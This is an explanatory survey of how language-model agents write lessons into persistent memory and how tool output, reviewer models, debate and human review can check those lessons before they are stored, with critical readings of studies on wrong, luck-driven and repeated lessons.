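# External checks on what AI agents write into their own memory: tools, other models, debate and human review

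## How agents store lessons, and where a check can enter

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), a system that predicts text, to carry out a task in several steps. The program sends the model a task description and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a database query. The model replies with an action, and the program executes it and sends the result back as text. Many agents also store short lessons about their own work and read them in later tasks. An external check on this memory uses a test result, a second model, a panel of critics or a human reader, not just the opinion of the model that wrote the lesson, before the lesson is trusted.

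In one call, a model can take into account only what fits in its context window, the limited text it reads before producing more. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) treats this window as the agent's working memory. The model retains nothing between calls, which *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) links to agents repeating the same reasoning errors. The usual remedy is persistent memory, a file, database or searchable index outside the model where text survives from one task to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that keeps a repository's conventions for weeks, whether or not it runs continuously.

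Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. Persistent memory leaves the weights alone and changes the input. In simplified form, Du's two equations for this are:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here π is the model with its fixed weights, xₜ is the current input, gₜ the current goals and aₜ the action. R selects relevant text from the memory Mₜ. After the action, U updates the memory using the environment's response oₜ and any score rₜ. The same π can therefore produce a different action when M holds different text. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Beyond Self-Reflection*. Without memory, a model called a translation tool with the arguments "English" and "Russian", and the tool rejected the call because it required two-letter codes. With a stored lesson about language codes in its context, the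 model sent "en" and "ru".

Developers can also train experience into a model's weights, but Du notes that such knowledge is hard to audit or delete and expensive to update. Du adds that most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect. A lesson in such a store starts as a readable sentence, so a program, another model or a person can check it before it goes in.

### The loop from attempt to next attempt

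The loop goes back to *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which splits the work into three roles. An Actor produces text and actions, an Evaluator scores the result, and a Self-Reflection model writes out what went wrong.

1. The Actor attempts the task and leaves a trajectory, the full record of the attempt: actions, tool responses and outcome.
2. An outcome signal marks the attempt as a success or a failure. For question answering, Shinn and colleagues compared the answer with the reference answer. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they used either a model's verdict or a hand-written rule, which flagged a run if the agent kept repeating an action with the same response or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests of its own.
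3. The Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory and the signal and writes a reflection, a text that says why the attempt went well or badly. A bare "fail" does not show which of thirty actions caused the failure, so the model has to infer it.
4. The program stores the text. A reflection, or advice drawn from one, becomes a lesson once the program keeps it for later use. Shinn and colleagues kept only the latest one to three reflections, to save space in the context window.
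5. Before the next attempt, the program retrieves stored text and places it in the context window. Three reflections fit in whole, while a larger memory needs a search.
6. The Actor tries again, with the same weights and a longer prompt.

The Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks with the hand-written rule as its signal. It solved 91 percent of HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4 alone. It did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone on MBPP, another Python set, and Shinn and colleagues traced this to the second step. Of the MBPP solutions that passed all of the model's own tests, 16.3 percent were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval. Reflection could not correct these wrong solutions because they had already been counted as successes.

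The third step can go wrong even when the signal is right. In one ALFWorld log that Shinn and colleagues reproduce, the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent picked up the mug at desk 1, where the lamp was, then walked to desk 2 and failed to switch on the lamp from there. In its reflection, the agent correctly noted that the lamp was on desk 1, but it blamed the order of its steps, saying it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. On the second attempt, it succeeded with the same order, taking the mug and then switching on the lamp, and the only change was that it did both at desk 1. Shinn and colleagues still accept the explanation about order in their caption. Anyone who judged the reflection by the next result would have approved the wrong diagnosis along with the correct location of the lamp.

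Reflexion's notes served retries of a single task, while *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carried lessons across tasks. Its system gathers attempts with Reflexion's retry loop. A language model then compares failed with successful trajectories and edits a running list of insights by adding, rewriting, upvoting or downvoting entries. Each new insight starts with a count of two. Upvotes and rewrites raise the count, downvotes lower it, and the program deletes the insight at zero. The model bases its votes on the agent's own trajectories, so they are more upkeep than an outside check.

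*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to judge each trajectory a success or a failure without a reference answer. The system distils both kinds of trajectory into items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a body of advice, and adds them directly to the store. A similarity search later selects items to include in the agent's instructions.

Memory of this kind can help without any gate on what gets stored. Across three models, ReasoningBank raised success on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points over the same agent without memory. But researchers have worked far more on retrieving stored text than on vetting it. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the stages of memory they touch, and counted 269 for retrieval and 87 for validation. Most of those 87 validate memories only by filtering them at retrieval. The collection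 isn't exhaustive, so the ratio is rough. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes MemGPT, an influential design that moves text between the context window and long-term storage, for having no explicit step that verifies facts before they enter memory.

### How a prior enters a lesson

A prior is an assumption or tendency that a model brings to a task from its training. Priors are mostly useful. In the desk-lamp log, the agent started by guessing that mugs are found in drawers and on desks and shelves, so it didn't have to search at random. Priors are harmful when the evidence allows several explanations and the model settles on the familiar one.

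Zhu and colleagues illustrate the damage with an airline booking. The rules forbid customers to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate. An agent tries to do so, and the system refuses. The agent concludes that it took its steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and retry. The lesson seems to come from experience, but it still recommends the forbidden payment. Zhu and colleagues do not say where the bad explanation came from. One plausible source is a prior expectation that software errors come from steps taken out of order, which is often true but false here.

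They call the result a self-confirmation trap, meaning that the agent made an error in the attempt and the stored lesson endorses or justifies that error. A note that the certificate payment failed would be an accurate record, not a trap. In their retail test domain, human annotators found traps in 5 to 22 percent of stored lessons, depending on how the system built its memory.

Further experience may not remove such a lesson. In Du's example, an agent wrongly concludes that an API always fails with a certain parameter, so it avoids the call and never collects the evidence that would overturn the belief. In the payment example, the agent does keep meeting refusals, but it can read each one as another mistake of order. Du mentions a partial remedy, making the agent cite specific episodes for every reflection. This would stop a baseless generalisation but do little about the certificate case,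 because the refusal really happened and the agent could cite it.

### Where the checks sit

A memory gate is any step that decides whether to store, change or reject a candidate lesson. Proposed gates differ in where they act in the agent's loop and what they add to it. Luo and colleagues sort reflection methods by whether corrections come from the model's internal knowledge, signals from the environment, or several agents with divided roles. A model that rereads its own reflection draws only on its internal knowledge. External checks draw on environmental signals, other agents or people.

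Tool results can enter before or after the reflection is written. In the first case, the program gives the writer the error message, test output or database state and asks for an explanation based on it. If the booking system's error message identifies the payment method as the problem, the writer is much less likely to blame the order than if the message is only "payment failed". In the second case, the program can test the draft lesson by having an agent follow the advice on a fresh case. A verifier, meaning a program or rule outside the model that scores an outcome, then reports whether the advice worked. In the booking example, the certificate payment would fail again after being reordered.

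Another model can review a lesson after it is drafted and before it is stored. The reviewer reads the lesson alongside the trajectory and, in some designs, the applicable rules, then approves, rewrites or rejects it. In the payment case, the value of the review depends on whether the reviewer reads the rule and connects it with the refusal. Reviewers usually only read the material. Zhu and colleagues, whose method relies on model reviewers, list as a limitation that the reviewers do not rerun the task.

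Debate happens at the same stage of the loop, but several critics argue about what to learn from the failure and can answer each other before settling on a lesson. One critic may bring up the payment rule, or one may persuade the others with a fluent story about step order.

Human review is usually the last check, in which a person approves the text before the program stores it. People can also intervene later. Human curation includes writing, editing, approving or deleting the notes an agent will read, at either stage. Ding and colleagues describe an interface that shows an agent's memories as objects a user can edit, delete and share. They add that it has no validation step to catch inconsistent edits, so a human correction can introduce new errors.

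### Measuring a gate

*ConsistencyGate* (2026) defines a gate as a function that takes candidate facts and the context they came from, and accepts or rejects each one. Its basic measure is the contamination rate, the share of stored items that are false. Gate precision is the share of stored items that are correct, and gate recall is the share of correct candidates that the gate lets through. Zhu and colleagues also use precision and recall, and add error rejection, the share of wrong candidates that the gate keeps out.

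Suppose an agent drafts 100 candidate lessons, 60 correct and 40 wrong. The figures are invented, and the random row shows the average result.

| Rule | Correct lessons stored | Wrong lessons stored | Gate precision | Gate recall | Error rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 60 | 40 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Store 50 at random | 30 | 20 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Store the 50 that a reviewer approves | 42 | 8 | 84% | 70% | 80% |

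The random row matters because discarding half the lessons at random removes half the errors without any judgement. A gate's error rejection therefore means little unless it beats random selection of the same size. The reviewer does, but it also rejects 18 correct lessons. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the task, since losing a lesson leaves the agent where it was, while a wrong lesson may lead it into a failure it would otherwise have avoided.

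Precision also depends on what share of the writer's drafts are correct. If 90 of the 100 drafts had been correct, the reviewer, with the same recall and error rejection, would have stored 63 correct lessons and 2 wrong ones. Its precision would have risen from 84 to 97 percent even though its judgement was no better. Precision figures from studies that use different pools of candidates are therefore hard to compare.

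All three measures require knowing which lessons are correct. The benchmarks in *ConsistencyGate* are built so that this is known. In deployment, as the paper acknowledges, an audit or human review would have to estimate it.

### Two questions to ask of every check

Checks differ in what information they add to what the writer already had. A test run supplies a new observation, and a person may know a rule that appears nowhere in the trajectory. A second model that reads only the first model's account of the refused payment has no new information, so it can object only if the account looks implausible.

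A check can miss a wrong lesson because it makes the same mistake as the writer. Two models with similar training, for example, may both find the story about step order convincing. Errors are correlated when two reviewers share them more often than chance would produce. The reviewer in the table approves 8 of 40 wrong lessons. Suppose a second reviewer has the same error rate and both must approve each lesson. About 2 of the 40 wrong lessons will get past both reviewers if their mistakes are unrelated, but all 8 will if they make the same mistakes. In that case, the second approval only makes the lessons look better checked than they are.

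## What happens when the writer of a lesson is its only judge

A model that approves its own lessons is the extreme case of correlated errors. When it rereads an explanation it wrote, it will probably make the same judgment it made while writing. Many memory systems, including ReasoningBank, still work this way. An external check is worth the extra effort only if it works better than self-approval.

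Researchers first studied this problem in models' answers to questions, before stored lessons were common. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled with intrinsic self-correction, which means fixing their first answer without outside feedback. On reasoning problems, their answers sometimes got worse. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) concludes that models can correct themselves this way if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, is zero. Its evidence comes from four models and six datasets, without error bars, so it hardly supports the paper's claim that the ability is universal.

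*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) later showed that models can correct some errors within the same answer. The errors were inserted into the models' chains of reasoning, and even some models without special training as reasoning models could recover. An inserted error is probably easier to catch than one of the model's own, because the model had no inclination to make it. Rereading also cannot supply a fact that is missing from the trajectory, such as whether a tool failed by chance.

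### Three causes of bad lessons

One cause of wrong lessons is noise in the outcome. A sound action can fail by chance and a poor one can succeed, so an agent that learns from a single attempt may reject the right choice. An agent can also misdiagnose a failure that had nothing to do with chance. In the airline example, the refusal would have happened every time, but the agent blamed the order of its steps. A lesson can also be too broad, so that the agent blindly applies advice from one context in another, which Du calls over-generalisation. "Travel certificates cannot pay for a reservation change" is correct in the airline example, but "Never pay with a travel certificate" would be too broad if the airline accepts certificates for new bookings.

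These causes need different checks. Repeating an action many times exposes noise, but here it would only confirm that the airline refuses the certificate, not why. The explanation has to come from the rule or a clear error message. To find out whether a lesson is too broad, someone has to try it on a case unlike the one that produced it.

The causes can also combine. A model that has to explain a chance failure may invent a fault and then turn it into general advice.

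### Chance failures and the next decision

In real tasks it is often impossible to tell whether a failure was bad luck. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) avoids this problem by scripting the outcomes. Each of its 256 artificial worlds is a routine job, such as exporting sales records, with two tools that do the same thing at the same cost. In a log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool, one succeeds 80 to 93 percent of the time and the other 50 to 70 percent. Nakayashiki chose the figures so that one more success or failure could not change which tool was better.

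Each world has four versions of a previous run, in which the agent picks either the better or the worse tool and the run either succeeds or ends in a temporary error. Picking the better tool is a good decision whatever the outcome, so a failure after it is bad luck by construction.

A model read one of these runs and wrote a lesson, using the instructions in ReasoningBank's released code with two small changes. The instructions depend on the outcome, and after a failure the model must think about why the attempt failed before proposing ways to prevent a repeat. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and one memory item, and named the tool it would call first. The memory item was the lesson from that run, the lesson from the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact about the job, or a bare order to use the worse tool.

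Eleven models took part, and each read only its own lessons. Nakayashiki published the protocol and analysis code before the main run, which produced 33,789 lessons and 90,084 valid answers. When the better tool had failed by chance, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time. The rate was 0.4 percent when they instead read an irrelevant item or the lesson from a success.

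The main measure also subtracts how readers react to a failure when their memory holds nothing relevant. After a success, both the lesson group and the irrelevant-item group chose the worse tool 0.1 percent of the time, which gives

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points,

with a 95 percent interval of 9.7 to 12.6. The worse tool's success rate is 15 to 43 points lower, so this amounts to roughly two to five extra failures per hundred runs that follow a chance failure.

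Luck in the other direction had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, readers chose it again 0.4 percent of the time with the lesson and 0.3 percent with the irrelevant item. Nakayashiki suggests that the two kinds of luck may differ because the failure instructions presuppose that something was at fault, whereas after a lucky success the log still contains evidence against the worse tool.

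Only part of the 11.2-point effect is clearly error. In half the worlds, the log included a sentence saying that failures were independent one-off events, and the effect was 4.2 points. In the other half, without that sentence, it was 18.1 points, but a reader could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken. Even so, the lesson gave these readers no new evidence about the tools.

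The models also differed widely. The table gives the share of runs in which each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The last two columns are for two attempted remedies.

| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Irrelevant item | Lesson, with note on judging decisions | Lesson, same instruction for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
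| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a simple setting, some current models can correctly judge the role of luck in their own results. In one world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance" and advised keeping the more reliable tool. But in another, Grok 4.7 drew a wrong diagnosis from a chance event, calling the historical success rate "a weak tie-break, not a health check".

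A lesson by Qwen 3.8 Max sensibly advised switching to the other backup tool in the same run if the first one failed. The reader took this as a reason to start the next run with the other tool, although the log showed 196 successes in 365 runs for that tool against 309 for the one that had just failed. The fault lies partly with the reader, who applied the advice outside its stated conditions. Nakayashiki did not measure how often this happened.

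Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 resisted a bare order in memory to choose the worse tool, but both were still swayed by bad lessons that gave a reason. When memory held only the order, Kimi K3 never chose the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 chose it in 4 of 1,024 answers.

Both remedies changed only the writing instructions. The note told the writer to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. It lowered the average rate from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. The single instruction, worded the same after success and failure, let the writer say that nothing needed to change. It lowered the rate to 3.1 percent. Neither remedy helped Mistral Large 4 much. The study also didn't include a tool that had really broken, and the same wording might stop an agent from learning about a real fault.

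The experiment tested one lesson, read once, in a choice between two tools. The effect also depended on readers knowing about the failure. When they read the same lesson after a success, they chose the worse tool only 0.2 percent of the time. No memory item restated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice. Nakayashiki, the sole author, used Claude for most of the design, programming and drafting, and no outside human reviewer has assessed the study. Claude models are among the best performers in the table, but a fixed rule, not a model, scored the answers.

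### How a deleted lesson can come back

A bad lesson also affects the evidence for later lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. A model abstracts a faulty rule from some trajectories, and an agent follows the rule in a new task. The new trajectory then contains the faulty actions, so a model that later abstracts lessons from it may write the same rule again, even without seeing the original. Deleting the first rule doesn't stop the cycle, because the trajectories remain.

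For a single round of lesson writing, they split the probability that this happens into three factors:

P = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the writer's material includes an attempt made with a suspect lesson in context, α is the chance that the new draft is then suspect too, and η is the chance that the system stores such a draft. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, their product P is 5 percent. A memory gate lowers η, and removing the affected trajectories lowers q. The formula does not imply that errors grow from round to round.

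To look for the cycle in their logs, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as suspect if at least three test attempts had retrieved it and those attempts succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than attempts without it. They then traced which lessons came from attempts made with a flagged lesson in context. In most of the six settings they examined, those lessons were themselves flagged more often than other lessons. The largest gap was 55 points, for the model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

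This is weak evidence that errors reproduce. Agents may retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, which would make sound advice look harmful. With only three retrievals, one failure lowers the success rate by 33 points, so chance alone can trigger a flag. The paper does not give group sizes and presents the result only as an association.

Their remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps trajectories and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task it works as follows:

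1. The program looks up similar past tasks and how well different uses of memory worked on them.
2. It picks one of four modes. The agent can read old trajectories directly, or a model can turn them into action patterns to imitate, a general strategy, or warnings drawn from failures.
3. The program retrieves up to five suitable trajectories, plus one success for contrast when the mode is warnings.
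4. The agent does the task with this material in its context.
5. The program stores the new trajectory and outcome, and discards the written guidance.

A misreading of one trajectory therefore lasts for one task, unless it affects the new trajectory. The benchmark supplies the outcomes, so the design does not remove luck. It may reduce the effect of luck, since the model can compare several attempts before drawing a conclusion.

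Wang and colleagues tested three open-weight models on ALFWorld, the shopping simulation WebShop and the science tasks of ScienceWorld. Each system went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9 percent success, against 53.5 for stored trajectories alone, 49.3 for trajectories and lessons together, and 49.0 for lessons alone. An agent with no memory averaged about 41 percent. On average, unchecked lessons were better than no memory, but adding them to trajectories lowered the success rate.

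The most direct comparison changed only whether the program kept the guidance after use. With Llama-4-Scout, discarding it raised success from 26.7 to 54.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 34.0 to 46.3 percent on WebShop. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gains were 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively. Keeping the guidance may have hurt because some lessons were wrong, or because they took up limited space in the context window.

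Throwing away all lessons also loses the good ones, and another of their experiments suggests that this can hurt performance. GPT-5.5 wrote matching sets of correct and incorrect skills (reusable procedures) for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23 percent of the tasks without skills, 40 percent with the correct ones and 20 percent with the incorrect ones. In this small test without error estimates, correct skills helped far more than incorrect ones hurt. A gate that rejects many correct lessons could therefore do more damage in this setting than one that lets a few wrong ones through.

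### Whether agents act on the lessons they read

All of this assumes that the content of a lesson affects what the agent does. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind ExpeL) tested that assumption in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) by tampering with memory. If an agent uses a piece of experience, damaging it should change the agent's behaviour. They distinguish raw experience (past trajectories) from condensed experience (the lessons and summaries drawn from them).

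The researchers altered trajectories and lessons in four memory systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank, across nine benchmarks. For trajectories, they removed the content, shuffled the steps or substituted an unrelated task. For lessons, they removed the text, corrupted key words, substituted irrelevant statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", or filled the space with symbols.

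Agents usually succeeded much less often with damaged trajectories, but damaged lessons mostly made little difference. In ExpeL, which supplies both, this held for Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger models were no more sensitive to the lessons' content. The exception was question answering, where agents often depended little on either kind of experience. On 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, Qwen3-32B answered 62 correctly with intact memory, 64 with symbols in place of lessons and 63 with irrelevant trajectories. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model already knew enough to answer without help.

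ReasoningBank gives agents only lessons, so trajectories could not have distracted the agents from them. Removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups of web tasks tested, but replacing them with corrupted text, irrelevant statements or symbols lowered it only a little, and sometimes raised it slightly.

These results may partly reflect good judgment, because the corrupted lessons contained visible error markers and a sensible agent would ignore a row of symbols. The results therefore do not show that agents also ignore fluent but wrong lessons, and Nakayashiki found that such lessons can change a decision. But if the agents in ReasoningBank had ignored the nonsense, they should have done as badly as agents without lessons, and they did better. Some of the benefit may come from having a block of text in that position, whatever it says.

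Zhao and colleagues partly attribute the weak influence of lessons to vague content. They also used gradients, which track how a model's output responds to small changes inside the model, to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to the output. In Qwen3-32B, lessons contributed little, while the record of the current attempt dominated the later layers.

Lessons did make agents perform worse in some cases. The researchers examined web tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. With Qwen3-32B, the main problem was distraction. In 62 to 79 percent of these failures, depending on the type of site, a lesson drew the agent away from what the user wanted. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on map tasks, half the failures came from jumping to conclusions, such as skipping a check because a lesson implied that an item should exist. Other agents applied lessons too broadly,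 for example by following advice about page layouts that did not match the page they were on.

The agent may barely use the memory that the gate has improved, so a cleaner memory does not guarantee better behaviour. A higher success rate after filtering also does not prove that the remaining lessons are more accurate, because filtering shortens the prompt and removes distractions, which could raise the rate on its own. A fair test would compare the gate with random deletion of the same number of lessons, and with meaningless text of the same length.

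In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new skill before it was stored, and success on WebShop rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. They did not test random deletion, so having fewer skills might account for some of the gain. When they added the approved skills to Anti-Persistence, success fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

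## Building reflections from tool output

A failed attempt usually leaves evidence behind, such as an error message, a failing test or a command that had no effect. In the basic Reflexion loop, the model receives the whole trajectory with a verdict of "fail" and has to find that evidence itself. A program can do the searching instead:

1. While the agent works, the program logs each action with the environment's response.
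2. After a failure, a parser (code that looks for fixed patterns in text) copies out the actions that failed and the responses to them. In a programming task, it copies the failing test and the error message.
3. The program puts this record into the prompt, usually next to the task description.
4. The model explains why each listed step failed and writes a plan or lesson that avoids the failure.
5. The program stores the text, with or without a further check.

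In the airline example, the record would contain the attempted certificate payment and the system's refusal. The model could still attribute the refusal to the order of its steps, but it could not omit the refusal or match it to the wrong action.

Asking the model to quote its evidence is easier, but the model then selects that evidence itself. It may quote a step that fits an explanation it has already generated, or paraphrase the log inaccurately. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a memory system that requires at least one piece of evidence for every stored lesson. The model can write or paraphrase the evidence itself, and the system does not check whether the evidence supports the lesson.

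### Tool-based critique of answers

Tool-based critique goes back to *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), which works on a single answer and stores nothing for later tasks. A model drafts an answer, checks it with a tool, writes a critique based on the tool's output, and revises the answer. It repeats this for up to three or four rounds. The tool is a web search for factual questions, a Python interpreter for mathematics problems that the model solves by writing a program, and a toxicity scorer for text that should be inoffensive.

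To find out how much the tools contributed, Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without them. On three sets of factual questions, critiques based on web searches raised ChatGPT's average score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by 7.7 points, compared with 2.3 points for critiques without searches. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with searches and showed no gain without them.

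The interpreter mattered less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 72.5 percent to 78.2 percent when it revised its programs using the interpreter's output, and to 77.0 percent when it revised them without that output, so most of the gain came from revision alone. The toxicity results are inflated because the same scorer guided the revisions and graded the final texts.

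A search can supply facts the model doesn't have. A model can often work out what a short program does by reading it, so running the program may give it little new information. This would explain why search helped more than the interpreter, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

### Reflections about the wrong task

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined what Reflexion agents write when they have to find the evidence themselves. It reanalysed public logs of a gpt-3.5-turbo agent that had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks. Each task has its own simulated household, or environment, which resets before every attempt and shows the agent the task description again.

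They wanted to detect agents that keep storing the same reflection. For reflections r₀, r₁, …, rₙ from one environment, their Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR) is

RRR = (number of rᵢ with i ≥ 1 and sim(rᵢ, rⱼ) ≥ 0.85 for some j < i) / n

Here sim measures how closely two texts match, with 1 for identical texts. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four nearly copy an earlier one, the RRR is 0.75. The RRR compares wording, so it misses a wrong diagnosis that the agent rephrases each time, and it would flag a correct lesson that the agent repeats.

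Dixit and colleagues call an environment frozen when its RRR is at least 0.5. Of the 50 environments where the agent failed at least once, 16 were frozen. The frozen environments took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve, compared with 1.5 for the others, and RRR correlated strongly with the number of attempts (0.81). Part of that correlation is built into the measure, since an agent that succeeds after one failure has written only one reflection and has nothing to repeat.

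The researchers then searched the 121 frozen reflections for the object each task was about and found it in none of them. In one environment, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. Dixit and colleagues use the term memory confabulation for cases where an agent stores a false account of the task and keeps acting on it even though it has the correct description.

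A frozen memory could be a result of a hard task rather than a cause of failure, so the researchers reran the 16 environments and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt. It had originally needed seven attempts for one and eight for the other. These two cases are the study's only direct evidence that the memory itself did harm. The agent did not solve the other 14 in ten attempts, even without memory.

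### Quoted evidence and extracted evidence

Dixit and colleagues tried both approaches on the same 16 environments. In the first, the model had to quote the failed step with the environment's response, give a cause in one sentence, and write a new plan. In the second, a parser extracted the failures by looking for actions that returned "Nothing happens" in ALFWorld and actions that the agent had repeated in a loop. The model then had to explain the listed failures without inventing its own interpretation.

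| Condition | Environments solved, of 16 | Reflections naming the right object | Average RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reflections | 0 (disputed below) | 0% | 0.64 |
| Memory wiped before each attempt | 2 | no reflections | no reflections |
| Model quotes the failed step | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Parser extracts the failed steps | 3 | 86% | 0.10 |
| Original method with gpt-4o-mini | 2 | 100% | 0.53 |

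Extraction made the reflections much more accurate about the object and much less repetitive, but the agent solved only one more environment than it did with no memory. The task in that environment was to examine a mug under a desk lamp, and the agent kept following a search plan that didn't fit the room. Once the prompt listed the commands that had done nothing, the agent looked for another lamp and succeeded. With one run per condition, a difference of one environment could easily be due to chance.

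The improvement in naming the object may also have little to do with the extracted failures. The new prompt restated the task and told the model to name exact objects, so a model could name the mug just by copying the task description. gpt-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without any extraction, so this error may be mostly a weakness of the older model. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that naming the right object doesn't make a diagnosis correct. gpt-4o-mini had other problems, such as sending lines from its written plan to the simulator as if they were commands.

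The baseline is also unclear. Dixit and colleagues write that the original agent solved none of the 16 environments within ten attempts, but their table lists an original solving time for each one, and twelve of these are below ten. The times add up to 121, which is also the number of reflections. The totals would match if the agent wrote one reflection after every failure and then succeeded. If the times are right, the original agent did far better than the agent with the remedy, and the model could solve most of the tasks.

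It is also unclear how an agent that believed it was dealing with a tomato eventually cooled the mug. The researchers identified each target object from the name of a task file, so they may have matched some of the old logs to the wrong files. This is a guess, but a result of exactly zero in 121 is reason to check.

Dixit and colleagues also applied the method to four programming problems from HumanEval on which reflections had frozen. The parser copied out the failing test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four problems both before and after the change, but it gained one problem and lost another. They attribute the loss to the new prompt disrupting an approach that had worked.

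Average RRR on these problems fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two of them on the first attempt and wrote no reflections, which scored as zero. On the two problems where it still wrote reflections, repetition rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. All 18 of those reflections mentioned the specific error, but the model still wrote nearly the same reflection each time.

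### Detailed feedback and pass/fail feedback

Dixit and colleagues attribute frozen memories to pass/fail feedback, which does not show which step went wrong. Their evidence is a comparison of Reflexion logs from four benchmarks. They class three of these as pass/fail, and count 32 percent of cases as frozen in ALFWorld, 82 percent in WebShop and 46 percent in HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). In the fourth, HumanEval, where unit tests identify the failure, the figure is 17 percent.

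The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the benchmarks differ in much more than their feedback. For HotpotQA, "frozen" means that the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts, which is a different measure from RRR. The paper also compares the agent's 5.9 percent correction rate on HotpotQA with 64 percent for ALFWorld and 83 percent for WebShop, but the last two figures appear to be repetition rates, for which a high value is bad.

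Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, varied the feedback and kept the tasks the same. They generated 50 small text games in TextWorld, each with three rooms and a two-step goal. A model submitted a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and tried again, up to four calls in total. The table shows how many games each model won.

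| Feedback after a rejected plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Position of the failed command and the command itself | 18 | 9 |
| Both of these and the commands allowed at that point, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Pointing to the failed command barely helped. The original message already gave its position, and the model could see its rejected plan, so the second row contains almost nothing new. The list of allowed commands did add information and produced most of the gain. Labelled fields worked no better than prose.

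Few real tools can list every valid alternative, though, and in a game this small the list may nearly reveal the answer. Both models are also small by current standards. Ray and Goyal tested repairs within a task rather than lessons for later tasks, but a model writing a lesson from the same feedback has the same information.

Stronger models can sometimes improve substantially when told only that their attempt failed. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared repeated attempts with feedback against the same number of independent attempts. On two sets of programming problems, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its code had failed raised its success rate by 17 to 26 points. The researchers suggest that the model can work out by itself why the code failed. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the same feedback changed the rate by at most 3.3 points.

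On questions that require specialist knowledge, a pass/fail verdict alone was nearly useless. Yen and colleagues took the requirements that a first answer missed and measured how many the best later answer met. The share was 36.5 percent for independent attempts, 34.4 percent for attempts with a verdict, and 36.8 percent for attempts with a critique from a model that had not seen the grading criteria. It rose to 73.8 percent when the critic had seen the criteria. Here too, detail helped when it contained information that the model could not have produced itself, although a critic with the grading criteria has far more information than most tools would provide.

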